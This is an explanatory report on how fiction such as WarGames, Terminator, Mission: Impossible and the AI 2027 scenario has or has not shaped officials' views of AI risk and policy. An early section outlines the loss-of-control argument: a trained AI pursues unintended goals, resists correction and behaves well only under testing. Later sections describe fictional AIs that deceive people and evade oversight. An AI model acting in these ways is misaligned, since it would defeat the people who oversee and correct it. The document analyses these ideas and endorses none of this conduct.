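# Fiction's reported influence on policymakers' views of AI risk

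## What it means for fiction to influence policy: Reagan and WarGames

Officials in Washington and London bring up the *Terminator* films in hearings and speeches about artificial intelligence (AI), and President Joe Biden reportedly watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain before he signed his 2023 executive order on AI. Some people think politicians fear AI because of what they have seen on screen, and that the rules they write are a response to fiction. Others think the worry has grounds unrelated to films, and that films only give politicians words to express it.

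Skynet and the Entity come up more than any other fictional systems. Skynet, in *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, is a computer network that the US military puts in charge of its weapons. It becomes self-aware, treats humanity as the enemy and starts a nuclear war, after which its machines hunt the survivors. The Entity, in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), is a rogue AI that tricks the crew of a Russian submarine into firing the torpedo that sinks them. It then spreads through the networks of banks, armies and spy agencies and falsifies what people see and hear on their devices. Governments race one another for the key that would let them control it.

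The argument that people could lose control of a real AI system, and be unable to direct, correct or stop it, does not depend on either story. Developers train these systems by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, rather than by writing out the behavior they want rule by rule. Because the measure is only a stand-in for what they want, training can produce a system that pursues a goal they never intended but that happened to earn high scores. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has money, computing power and access to other machines, so a capable system with the wrong goal would tend to resist correction, and might behave well during testing. None of this requires consciousness, malice or a robot body. Critics dispute particular steps, but these are questions about machine learning that a film cannot settle. The main ones are whether trained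 systems have goals stable enough for the argument to apply, and whether testing and oversight will improve as fast as the systems do.

The source of a worry therefore doesn't determine whether it is sound. A president could get a well-founded concern from a silly film, or a baseless one from an expert briefing. Whether fiction has influenced policy is a historical question, and "influence" can mean at least four things, each requiring different evidence.

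*Exposure* means that a policymaker saw the film or read the scenario. A diary entry or a witness is enough to establish exposure, but it is weak evidence of influence because policymakers watch many films. A *reference* occurs when a policymaker, witness or reporter names a fictional work while discussing policy. A transcript can show that someone mentioned the work, but not that it changed anyone's view. A senator who formed an opinion years earlier on other grounds may mention Skynet because the audience knows it.

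An *agenda effect* occurs when a work of fiction makes an official ask about a problem or treat it as more urgent. The evidence has to show that the official took up the problem after seeing or reading the work and had not been pressing it before. Ideally, a note from the time or a witness links the work to the official's interest. The evidence also has to account for other possible triggers, such as a briefing in the same weeks. A *content effect* is a change in what a law, order or directive says. It is harder to establish because it takes earlier and later drafts, or a drafter's account, to show that a provision came from the story and not from advice the drafters already had.

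### From Camp David to NSDD-145

The best-documented case is forty years older than the current debate and concerns computer security. *WarGames* opened in American cinemas on June 3, 1983. In the film, a teenager played by Matthew Broderick dials into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, mistakes what he finds for a game, and nearly starts a third world war. The journalist Fred Kaplan gave the standard account of what followed in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), and he tells the story at greater length in the first chapter of *Dark Territory*, his history of cyber war.

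President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on Saturday, June 4. Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's two writers, had known the Reagans since his childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, he recalls that he phoned Nancy Reagan's office and arranged the screening.

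The following Wednesday Reagan met cabinet members, his national security staff and sixteen members of Congress to discuss nuclear missiles and arms negotiations. According to Kaplan, he put down his index cards at one point and asked whether anyone else had seen the film. Nobody had, so he described the plot in detail while some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey, who was used to such questions from Reagan, said he would look into it.

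Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense who acted as the Pentagon's liaison with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. A week after the meeting, Vessey told Reagan, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." Memos, working groups and studies followed, and Latham took charge of drafting a directive. On September 17, 1984, fifteen months after asking his question, Reagan signed the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, usually called NSDD-145. It set up a steering group of senior officials and a committee chaired by Latham's office, and it made the director of the NSA the "national manager" for the security of these systems.

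Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat with a strong record on civil liberties, objected to that last provision because it gave a foreign-intelligence agency a role in domestic computing, and Congress passed his bill to remove that role. Any urgency the film had created then faded. According to Kaplan, the subject dropped out of high-level politics for about a dozen years, and when real intrusions revived it under President Clinton, senior officials had forgotten the directive or never heard of it.

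Separately, lawmakers in Congress watched clips of the film at hearings on whether the country needed a law against hacking, technology and privacy lawyer Kevin Bankston wrote in New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018). He adds in the MEL Magazine history that the film was treated there as a realistic picture of the threat. The hacking provisions that Congress put into a larger crime bill in 1984 were the first in federal law, and they led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main US statute on the subject. Bankston calls all this a direct response to *WarGames*, but the clips alone don't establish that. They are unusually concrete references to the film, but they may have persuaded undecided members or merely illustrated a bill that already had the votes. Determining which would require drafts of the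 bill and the members' own reasons for backing it.

### What the documents confirm

Records from 1983 support the beginning of Kaplan's story. The White House's *Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983) shows that the Reagans watched "War Games" on the evening of June 4, and that the president met with congressional leaders in the Cabinet Room for about 45 minutes on the morning of June 8. A staff memo in the White House's *Briefing Papers for President's Scheduled Appointments* (1983) names the sixteen lawmakers who came, which matches Kaplan's count. Vessey appears on the list of expected participants. The planned agenda covered a recent economic summit and the arms talks, with twenty minutes for comments and discussion, and did not mention computers. This is consistent with Reagan departing from his index cards, but does not prove that he did.

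The evidence is thinner for the exchange itself, in which Reagan put his question to Vessey and Vessey replied a week later. Kaplan writes that the story comes from interviews with participants and from documents in the Reagan Library, but he does not identify the source of each detail in his article. He published the exact words more than thirty years after the event. The diary entries for June 9 to 16 show no separate meeting with Vessey, although the National Security Council, where a chairman of the Joint Chiefs would normally sit, met on June 10 and June 16. Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, was at the Camp David screening and agrees that Reagan later raised the film with members of Congress. He also remembers, in the MEL Magazine history, that Nancy Reagan was the first to ask whether such a thing could happen, as soon as the film ended. None of this contradicts Kaplan,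 but it means that the whole case depends on people's memories of the exchange.

The paper trail resumes with a routing slip dated September 7, attached to an early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The slip alerted the deputy director of central intelligence that Ken deGraffenreid, of the National Security Council staff, had convened a small group to rewrite Jimmy Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from a draft that the NSA had prepared. The slip's author singled out the addition of computers to the policy as a significant change and noted that the NSA's role was controversial.

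These details fit Kaplan's account, in which officials who had to answer a presidential question may well have started from the nearest existing directive and added computers to it. But the 1977 policy could also have been due for revision, and officials would have added computers anyway because computing and telecommunications were merging, which is the reason the signed directive gives. The timing and the new subject favor Kaplan's account, but neither the early draft nor the released text of NSDD-145 mentions the film.

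A House subcommittee was also pressing for change. In April 1984, five months before Reagan signed the directive, it published a report on computer security and privacy that, by the later account of GAO, Congress's audit office, stressed the need to revise federal guidance. GAO's testimony *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) judged the finished directive to be in line with the main thrust of the subcommittee's recommendations. Some new federal policy on computer security was probably coming in the mid-1980s even without *WarGames*. The film can plausibly be credited with the president's personal interest, and perhaps with the timing of the directive.

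### The experts behind the film

Reagan's question was already familiar to the people who answered it, though it was new to him. In April 1967 Willis Ware, the head of computer science at RAND, a think tank funded largely by the Air Force, warned that computers on a shared network would be open to intruders. The Pentagon was about to build such a network, the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. The project's chief scientist, Lawrence Roberts, begged his superior not to impose a security requirement, which he said would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first airplane had to fly fifty miles with twenty passengers. By the end of the 1970s some NSA analysts had reached the same conclusion as Ware, because they knew how deeply their own agency had penetrated Soviet communications and reasoned that the Soviets could do the same to them. The NSA already had a Computer Security Center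 before Reagan took office.

Ware also advised the film's screenwriters, Lasker and Walter Parkes. They wanted to know whether their hero could really reach a NORAD computer by telephone, since the military presumably kept its machines off public lines. Lasker called RAND and got an appointment with Ware, who had helped design NORAD's software. In Kaplan's account, Ware told them that the system was supposed to be closed but that some officers left a port open so they could work from home on weekends. Lasker remembers the advice similarly. The plot device that alarmed Reagan was thus based on a real weakness Ware had described, and it reached the president through a film after Ware's own warnings had gone unheeded for sixteen years. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls it the "WarGames effect" when consultants use a film to win attention for a problem they already take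 seriously.

Reagan asked whether the film's story was plausible before the administration acted on it. The official who answered, Latham, had independent grounds for his answer, since he had worked in signals intelligence and knew what the NSA was doing to Soviet and Chinese systems. Still, this was a check by insiders. Latham was an old friend of Ware's, he answered within a week, and the directive he then drafted gave new authority to his own office and to the agency where he had once worked. A skeptic could say that officials used the film as an opening they had been waiting for. That would still be an agenda effect, and on Kaplan's evidence it is a good example. Four days after seeing the film, at a meeting about something else, the president raised a problem he is not known to have raised before, and his staff went to work on it.

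An effect on the directive's content is much harder to find. The September 1983 draft already called these systems vulnerable to "interception, unauthorized electronic access, and related means of technical exploitation," and the signed text uses nearly the same phrase. This is signals intelligence language, and the draft began at the NSA. A later White House draft, with the same title as the final directive, shows that officials were still adjusting the wording. That draft had the government working with private companies to identify sensitive systems, but in the final directive the White House promised only to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" them. Such changes come from negotiation among agencies, and no provision depends on anything in the film's plot.

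NSDD-145 dealt with eavesdroppers and intruders, and its released text has no provision on how far the military should let a computer decide. *WarGames* raised both concerns. The NORAD computer that the boy reaches by modem is an AI that runs simulated wars and comes close to launching real missiles, and Lasker says he and Parkes meant the film to argue for keeping human beings in the decision to use nuclear weapons. By Weinberg's account, this was the part that stayed with Reagan. Writing in The Washington Times (2018), he said that of the hundreds of films they watched together, *WarGames* was the only one he knew to have affected the president's thinking. But he says it reinforced a fear of accidental nuclear war that Reagan already had, and he denies that any film shaped Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union.

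## Reports of what leaders watched and read: Biden and Vance

Kaplan traced Reagan's question from a Cabinet Room meeting to a signed directive. The record on President Biden and *Dead Reckoning* is much thinner. It consists of a few sentences and one quotation in an article that the Associated Press (AP) published on the morning of October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order on AI. Almost everything written since about the film and the order comes from that passage.

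### What the AP reported

Josh Boak and Matt O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, wrote that the issue of AI was "seemingly inescapable" for Biden. As an example, they reported that he relaxed one weekend at Camp David by watching the film, and they described its opening, in which the Entity sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched it with him and told the reporters that "if he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

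Reed phrased his remark as a slightly joking conditional. He assumed that Biden was already worried and implied that the film gave him more reasons to be, but he did not say that Biden later raised those reasons or asked anyone to act on them. Boak and O'Brien did not write that the film caused the order or changed it.

Most of their account of how Biden formed his views is about things other than the film. His science advisory council devoted parts of two meetings to AI, and his Cabinet discussed it at two more. He questioned technology executives and civil society advocates at several gatherings. At one, in a San Francisco hotel in June, he told the advocates to take as long as they needed. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist talked to him about using AI to study the origins of the universe, and another scientist showed him how it could model extreme weather. Aides showed him fake images of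 himself and his dog, and he heard a demonstration of voice cloning, which can turn three seconds of someone's speech into a fake conversation. Reed called that technology "incredible and terrifying," much stronger language than he used about the film.

The article also attributes Biden's hurry to his belief that the government had been late to deal with social media and that young Americans were now suffering for it. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled being told that they could not move "at a normal government pace" on AI.

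### How "plenty more to worry about" became "inspired"

Two days after the AP article, Paige Hagy and Rachyl Jones (2023) wrote in Fortune's *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. Later in the article, they acknowledged that the order had been months in the making and that AI had alarmed him before he saw the film. Other outlets omitted these qualifications. ComicBook.com's *Mission: Impossible - Dead Reckoning Made President Joe Biden Afraid of AI* described him as "inspired to issue such an order" by the film, and the columnist Taylor Millard wrote that it had reportedly left him "shaken," a word that neither Reed nor the AP used.

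Some writers went further and attributed the causal claim to Reed. The Blaze's *Villain in action movie helped prompt Joe Biden's latest executive order* cites Reed for the statement that the screening made Biden more determined to act, but the quotation printed below it does not contain that claim. The Western Journal stated that the film had "absolutely influenced" Biden and that Reed had said so. It also credited Reed with singling out the submarine scene, but in the AP article the submarine appears in the reporters' own summary of the plot.

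In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner collected six such headlines within days of the signing. Drezner, who has written a book on zombies and international relations, is open to the idea that fiction affects policy, but he judged the film's role "modest at best." He guessed from Reed's words that the fake images had made more of an impression on Biden, and the film more on Reed. He also found that none of the articles under the headlines had any information about the order beyond what the AP had reported. The amount of coverage therefore adds no evidence, since it all depends on the AP's interview with Reed.

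Some headlines conflict with their own articles. The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible* contradicts the AP's account of months of meetings, and the article itself acknowledges that other things had also convinced Biden. Giant Freakin Robot's *Mission: Impossible Is Shaping White House Policy Towards AI* ends by saying that Biden would have drafted a similar order without the film.

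### The dates

Whether the film could have had an agenda effect depends first on the order of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | Biden discusses AI with civil society advocates in San Francisco |
| July 12, 2023 | *Dead Reckoning* opens in American cinemas |
| July 21, 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House, which says it is developing an executive order |
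| A weekend, date not public | Biden watches the film at Camp David |
| October 26, 2023 | Biden and his aides review and finalize the order in the Oval Office, in a 30-minute meeting that runs to 70 |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs the order |

The White House publicly committed to an order within nine days of the film's opening. Only one weekend fell between the two dates, and officials must have been working on the idea before they announced it. Unless Biden saw the film at a private screening before its release, it is very unlikely to have been the reason he wanted an order.

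Without a date for Biden's viewing, it is unclear whether the film added urgency later. A remark from him in July could have affected the text, since most of the drafting still lay ahead, but by October it was nearly finished. The president's daily diary records the evening of Reagan's screening, and Biden's may eventually do the same, but the public cannot request his presidential records until January 2030. Even with a date, showing an agenda effect would require some sign that Biden acted on the film, as Reagan did when he questioned General Vessey, and nobody has reported one.

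### The order and the film

The order's main requirement was that the leading developers share safety test results with the government. Biden imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defense. He also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write testing standards and the Commerce Department to issue guidance on labeling AI-generated content. Other parts dealt with privacy, civil rights, consumer protection, scientific research and workers. Little of this appears in *Dead Reckoning*, where the danger comes from a single rogue system.

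The most obvious overlap is deception, since the Entity fakes voices and images and the order has provisions on labeling fakes. But Boak and O'Brien are most specific about another cause for these provisions. They wrote that the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labeling and watermarking, and that he wanted to stop swindlers from calling older people in a relative's voice. They also reported that labor and civil rights groups pressed the administration to address harms already taking place, which would account for other parts of the order.

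The order's definitions also overlap with the film, though this has been noticed less. The order's reporting rules covered powerful models that could pose serious risks to security, and one example it gave of such a risk was the "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception, which is close to what the Entity does. AI researchers had been warning about this kind of loss of control for years. In May 2023, before the film opened, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The commitments that companies made on July 21 already included testing whether models could copy themselves. The drafters did not need a film to think of the clause, and no draft or drafter's account connects it to one.

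President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Some government testing has since returned in a weaker form. According to The Blaze, a 2026 order sets up a classified process for deciding which models are powerful enough to warrant assessment, but developers choose whether to submit them.

An opinion piece on Fox News uses the Biden episode as a "prominent example" of the error of relying on fictional scenarios to regulate AI. It quotes the AP passage accurately and then moves straight to the signing of the order, so its only evidence that the film influenced the order is that Biden watched it first. It does not identify a provision that came from the film, and it omits the meetings and demonstrations that the AP also described. A critic could still fairly object that a president's aide chose to mention an action film at all when explaining a major policy.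 But that objection is about how the White House presented the order, and it is compatible with Drezner's view that the film had little to do with the order's contents.

The record best supports the view that the film at most reinforced a concern Biden already had. Reed's account establishes that Biden watched the film, but the reference to it is Reed's, and the AP article includes no comment on it from Biden.

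### Vance and AI 2027

Vice President JD Vance described his own reading in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025), published as *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted much of the exchange on AI in *AI #117*. After listing some dangers that worried him, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He added that he had not listened to the podcast.

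He named neither the paper nor the man, but there is little doubt about either. Less than a week earlier, Douthat had published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), a conversation with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo was lead author on a scenario, published in April, that told its forecast as a story.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, presents their best guess about the arrival of superhuman AI, based on extrapolated trends, wargames, expert feedback and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. Kokotajlo had some standing as a forecaster because his 2021 blog post about the next five years of AI had turned out largely right. Alexander announced the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated."

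The scenario runs to about fifty pages and proceeds month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI systems to automate its own research, so each generation of systems builds the next one faster. Chinese spies steal its secrets. OpenBrain's engineers find signs that their models are deceiving them, but pausing would mean losing the lead to a Chinese rival only about two months behind. In one of the two endings, the AI kills everyone by 2030 to make room for more solar panels, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In the other, people survive but power becomes irreversibly concentrated, according to Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox's (2026) introduction to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo.

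Douthat then asked Vance about the scenario's central problem, whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He specified that he did not mean "the ultimate Skynet scenario." Vance said he did not know. If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He also said that the American government was not equipped to provide moral leadership on AI and that the Catholic Church was.

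Mowshowitz, who shared the scenario's concerns, was pleasantly surprised by Vance's answer. He thought Vance was taking the situation seriously, and treated the reply as an opening bid from someone who might accept a pause if China joined it. The critic SE Gyges wrote in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* that if the scenario was meant to make officials take a pause seriously, it had "failed completely," since Vance still saw a pause mainly as a way of losing to China. One sympathetic reader replied that US officials had treated new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade, and that getting a vice president to discuss a pause without dismissing it was an achievement for any piece of writing.

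To tell whether *AI 2027* changed Vance's view of a pause, we would need to know what he would have said about one before he read the scenario. His nearest earlier statement is a speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out. *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Thomas Adamson and Aamer Madhani, 2025) reported that he warned there that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Someone can prefer light regulation and still be unsure about a pause in an emergency, so the speech and his later remarks about a pause don't show that he changed his mind.

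The rest of the Rome interview suggests that Vance did not accept *AI 2027*'s picture of the future. He expected a "relatively slow pace of change" in the economy and predicted that automation would give truck drivers better hours and higher pay. He worried most about teenagers forming attachments to chatbots and no longer dating. He also mentioned the collapse of cybersecurity, which is closer to the scenario, but did not say he got the idea there. In Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, Matthew Yglesias credited Vance with engaging with the subject at all, but thought his optimism about jobs was a pitch to the technology industry.

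Vance has since become more uneasy in public. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) quotes him discussing AI companies and the Antichrist on a Christian podcast, and contrasts his tone with the administration's support for deregulation and data centers. These worries are religious and social, in line with what he said in Rome about chatbots and the Church, and show no obvious influence from Kokotajlo. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his views might translate into policy.

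In an online comment, one sympathetic reader of *AI 2027* cautioned against overestimating its success. The commenter pointed out that a vice president engaging with a scenario is still far from an administration changing its priorities because of it. The commenter had the impression that the scenario would achieve more if Kokotajlo's team followed it up with meetings, short memos and draft legislation.

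### Is a written scenario fiction?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus believes that the AI 2027 scenario influenced policy for the worse. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, written after Kokotajlo pushed back his expected dates, Marcus calls it "a work of fiction, not a work of science." He had allowed from the start that events could conceivably go as the scenario described, but he thought this very unlikely and found the reasoning behind its main prediction thin. According to Marcus, the change in dates angered Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, who felt that he had been "sold a bill of goods."

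Marcus describes the opposite influence from the one that worries Fox News. He thinks stories like this help AI companies by persuading investors and officials that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what people can do, is very close. In his view, this led to a national policy of racing to build it. Krishnan's complaint, as Marcus tells it, suggests that a White House official had paid attention to the forecast. But Marcus names no decision that the scenario changed. His evidence is that its talking points resembled Washington's, which is weak because American officials were already talking about a race with China.

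The change in Kokotajlo's forecast is also smaller than Marcus suggested. Marcus wrote that Kokotajlo no longer expected AGI this decade, but Rodriguez and Cox report that by July 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, about a year later than in the scenario.

The journalist Mike Pearl made a broader case against the genre in June 2026, in Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*. He groups *AI 2027* with a story about white-collar unemployment that caused stocks to dip and with "Europe 2031," in which Europe is shut out of the AI race. Citing the Guardian, he reports that members of the European Parliament had read "Europe 2031" and that it had informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats. If so, it got closer to the working level of government than *AI 2027* is known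 to have, though it is about Europe's dependence on foreign technology, not loss of control. Pearl, who has himself published a book of hypothetical scenarios, says that such writers choose a frightening ending and work backwards, and that readers treat the result as a prediction whatever the author tells them.

Kokotajlo describes the opposite procedure. He told Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast in August 2026 that *AI 2027* was not a story "we made up to be interesting," and that at each point he and his co-authors had written down what they thought most likely to happen next. If one accepts his account, it answers the charge about method but not Pearl's point about readers, who see one vivid sequence of events and may forget how many others were possible.

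AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* defends scenarios mainly as a way of testing plans. It argues that many proposals sound sensible until someone writes out, step by step, what would happen if a government adopted them. While drafting a later scenario, for example, the group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause, then realized that neither side could check the other's compliance because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The group added a crash program to develop it, and its own policy priorities changed as a result. That scenario became *AI 2040*, which the group offers as a recommendation. It puts the chance that governments will adopt something like it at 5 to 20 percent.

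They also concede to critics that a detailed story can make its writers overconfident, and that people tend to rate an event as more probable when they can easily imagine it. As a remedy, they propose writing many scenarios with different starting points. The British government already does this. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from GO-Science, the office that advises ministers on science, combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures. GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of each. It left out any new action by the UK government so that officials could use the stories to test their own policies.

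## Terminator in Congress, the Pentagon and the British government

In several well-known cases, an interviewer, a reporter or a headline writer, rather than the official, brought up *The Terminator*. A transcript of an official's public remarks usually shows who mentioned a film first and what the question was. Some officials brought up *The Terminator* themselves, whether to warn people, to calm them down or to name a problem quickly.

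### Two generals

General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, raised *The Terminator* unprompted in January 2016. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had asked him whether the military should invest more in unmanned submarines and driverless supply convoys. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), Selva replied that building such vehicles was relatively simple. The harder problem was what he called the "terminator conundrum": what to do about a machine that can kill and has its own intelligence, when nobody can be sure how it will behave.

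O'Hanlon suggested that a smart mine already makes a decision of this kind. Selva answered that a mine follows code that an engineer wrote and tested, so its behavior is known in advance. He was willing to let an AI weapon learn for itself how to recognize a target and then find one, but he said a human had to decide whether to attack. He said that whether to go further was a question for national and international debate.

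He brought up the film again that August at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, where, according to *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016), he said that humans would always be part of the equation. Garamone (2017), writing for the Pentagon's news service, reports his argument that countries had to settle the limits first, because without them nobody would have a baseline for judging whether someone was on the way to building "something like a Terminator" with "no conscience."

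Selva also made the case without the film in July 2017, when Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, questioned him about autonomous weapons at a hearing. Selva warned of "a set of robots that we don't know how to control." IBTimes UK reported this under the headline *Sentient killer robots could go rogue, warns top US general*, although his point was about control, not sentience. Selva seems to have taken little from the film beyond a memorable label. A Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons had required human judgment over the use of force since 2012.

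In March 2019, Peters asked a similar question of Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, this time about the panel's biggest ethical concerns over military AI. Shanahan had previously led Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. In the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-502*, he says that Maven's algorithms are "light years away from SKYNET and full autonomous weapon systems" and that his main concern is how well the algorithms perform. Later in the hearing, he described almost the opposite problem. People in the military who had never handled an AI tool did not believe in it, and he had to convince them that it was "real, and not just science fiction."

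### Lawmakers and their voters

Several lawmakers also named films to play down fears of AI. In 2017 John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, co-chaired a new congressional caucus on AI and were promoting a bill that would have set up an advisory committee. When an NPR interviewer asked why they had formed the caucus, Olson said that his generation heard "AI" and thought of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer turns on the crew. "That is not the AI we know right now," he said. Asked about Elon Musk's warnings, Delaney acknowledged that "we all think about the Terminator movies" and imagined drones that could kill 10,000 people in 30 seconds. But he expected "a thousand opportunities for human intervention" before anything like that happened. The advice not to gauge AI by the movies is from the headline of NPR's *Lawmakers*, and neither man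 puts it that way in the published highlights.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, used *The Terminator* to argue against regulation. In *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*, published by his office, he complained of "Terminator-style fearmongering" in the news and credited the success of American internet companies to the government's light regulation in the 1990s. The film can thus help opponents of AI rules, who can attribute people's worries about loss of control to its influence.

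On May 16, 2023, after OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had testified to a Senate subcommittee, reporters asked him how quickly AI could become "self-aware" if Congress did not regulate it. Altman said that people should think of AI as "a tool, not a creature." When Fox News asked for examples of "scary AI," he named a system that could design new pathogens and one that could hack into computers. Colton and Murray (2023) made the link to *The Terminator* in *Anti-'Terminator': AI not a 'creature' working toward self-awareness, OpenAI CEO Altman says*, where they wrote that the question about self-awareness had "echoes" of the films.

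Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired that subcommittee, came closest to saying that fiction was putting pressure on Congress. Opening another hearing in July 2023, he said that people at home and around the country kept telling him AI was scary. He could talk to them about curing diseases, but they were riveted by "the science fiction image of an intelligence device out of control." *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, his office's transcript, shows that he was describing his voters. He then told the witnesses, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, that their written testimony, which he called objective and based on facts, had reinforced those fears.

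His office put another line from the speech at the top of its press release: "The future is not science fiction or fantasy." A critic later cited it as a case of mixing fiction with fact. Blumenthal used similar wording repeatedly. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the May hearing, he calls AI tools "no longer fantasies of science fiction," and in its *Transcript* of a later hearing with company insiders, he says human-level AI is "very far from science fiction."

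The critic has a point about the July speech. Blumenthal began with a fake of his own voice, which was already possible, and went on to an AI that resists being turned off and one that launches a nuclear response to an attack that never happened. The nuclear scenario closely resembles the plot of *WarGames*. He then described the future as "here and now," without separating what AI could already do from what experts feared it might do. But his proposals were more ordinary. He wanted licenses for high-risk developers, outside testing, limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and labels on AI-generated content. He presented several of them as points of growing consensus from earlier hearings.

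By 2026, members of Congress could ask about extinction without mentioning a film. At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable that April, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction." *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article reproduced by Representative Min's office, links the members' anxiety to Anthropic's announcement that it was restricting its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. The only reference to fiction in the article is a compliment from Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, who said that a panelist's automated factories were "the closest thing to Star Trek I've ever seen."

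### Bletchley Park and after

On November 2, 2023, the second day of Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, science secretary Michelle Donelan told Times Radio that losing control of AI was the risk that concerned her most. She described it as "much more hypothetical in nature" but said it would have the gravest ramifications. The interviewer asked whether this was the "Terminator scenario." She replied that it was "one potential area where it could lead" but that there were "several stages before that."

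The Independent's *What to expect from AI Safety Summit today* reports this exchange accurately near the end, but its headline has Donelan warning of a "Terminator-style 'loss of control'." London Loves Tech also opens with her warning of a "Terminator style" scenario, and mentions only further down that someone had put the phrase to her. The reports have some basis, since she did not reject the comparison, but anyone who read only the top of either article would think she had brought up the film herself, when she was answering a question about it and tried to qualify the comparison.

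Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, was asked the same day whether a Terminator-style rise of the machines was possible. He said it was important "to not be alarmist" and that people in the industry disagreed, but that there was a case for believing AI could pose a risk "on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war." His reason was that the developers themselves had raised the risk. His wording closely follows the one-sentence statement that the heads of the leading companies had signed in May. The headline in The National, *Rishi Sunak warns on Terminator AI threat to nuclear systems* (McElroy, 2023), went much further than the remarks quoted in the article. Those remarks compare the scale of the risk from AI with that of pandemics and nuclear war, and none is about AI getting into nuclear systems, which is what happens in the film.

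A week later Donelan brought up science fiction herself. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), in Hansard, the House of Commons record, quotes her as saying that "what was once considered science fiction is quickly becoming science fact." Her examples were systems that write poetry and help doctors detect cancer. She cited "countless experts" for the danger of humans losing control.

Donelan did not ask for a law, however. Labour's Matt Rodda complained that all the companies' commitments were voluntary, and Greg Clark, the Conservative who chaired the Science and Technology Committee, regretted that the government had no AI bill planned. Donelan told them that ministers needed to understand the risks better before legislating. The ministers who drew the most *Terminator* headlines set up a testing institute and resisted calls for binding rules, so Britain in 2023 offers little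 evidence that fear of the Terminator leads to hasty regulation.

In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control." He said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios." In December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called loss of control a risk that "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention." Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told MPs the same month that she was considering action in specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill."

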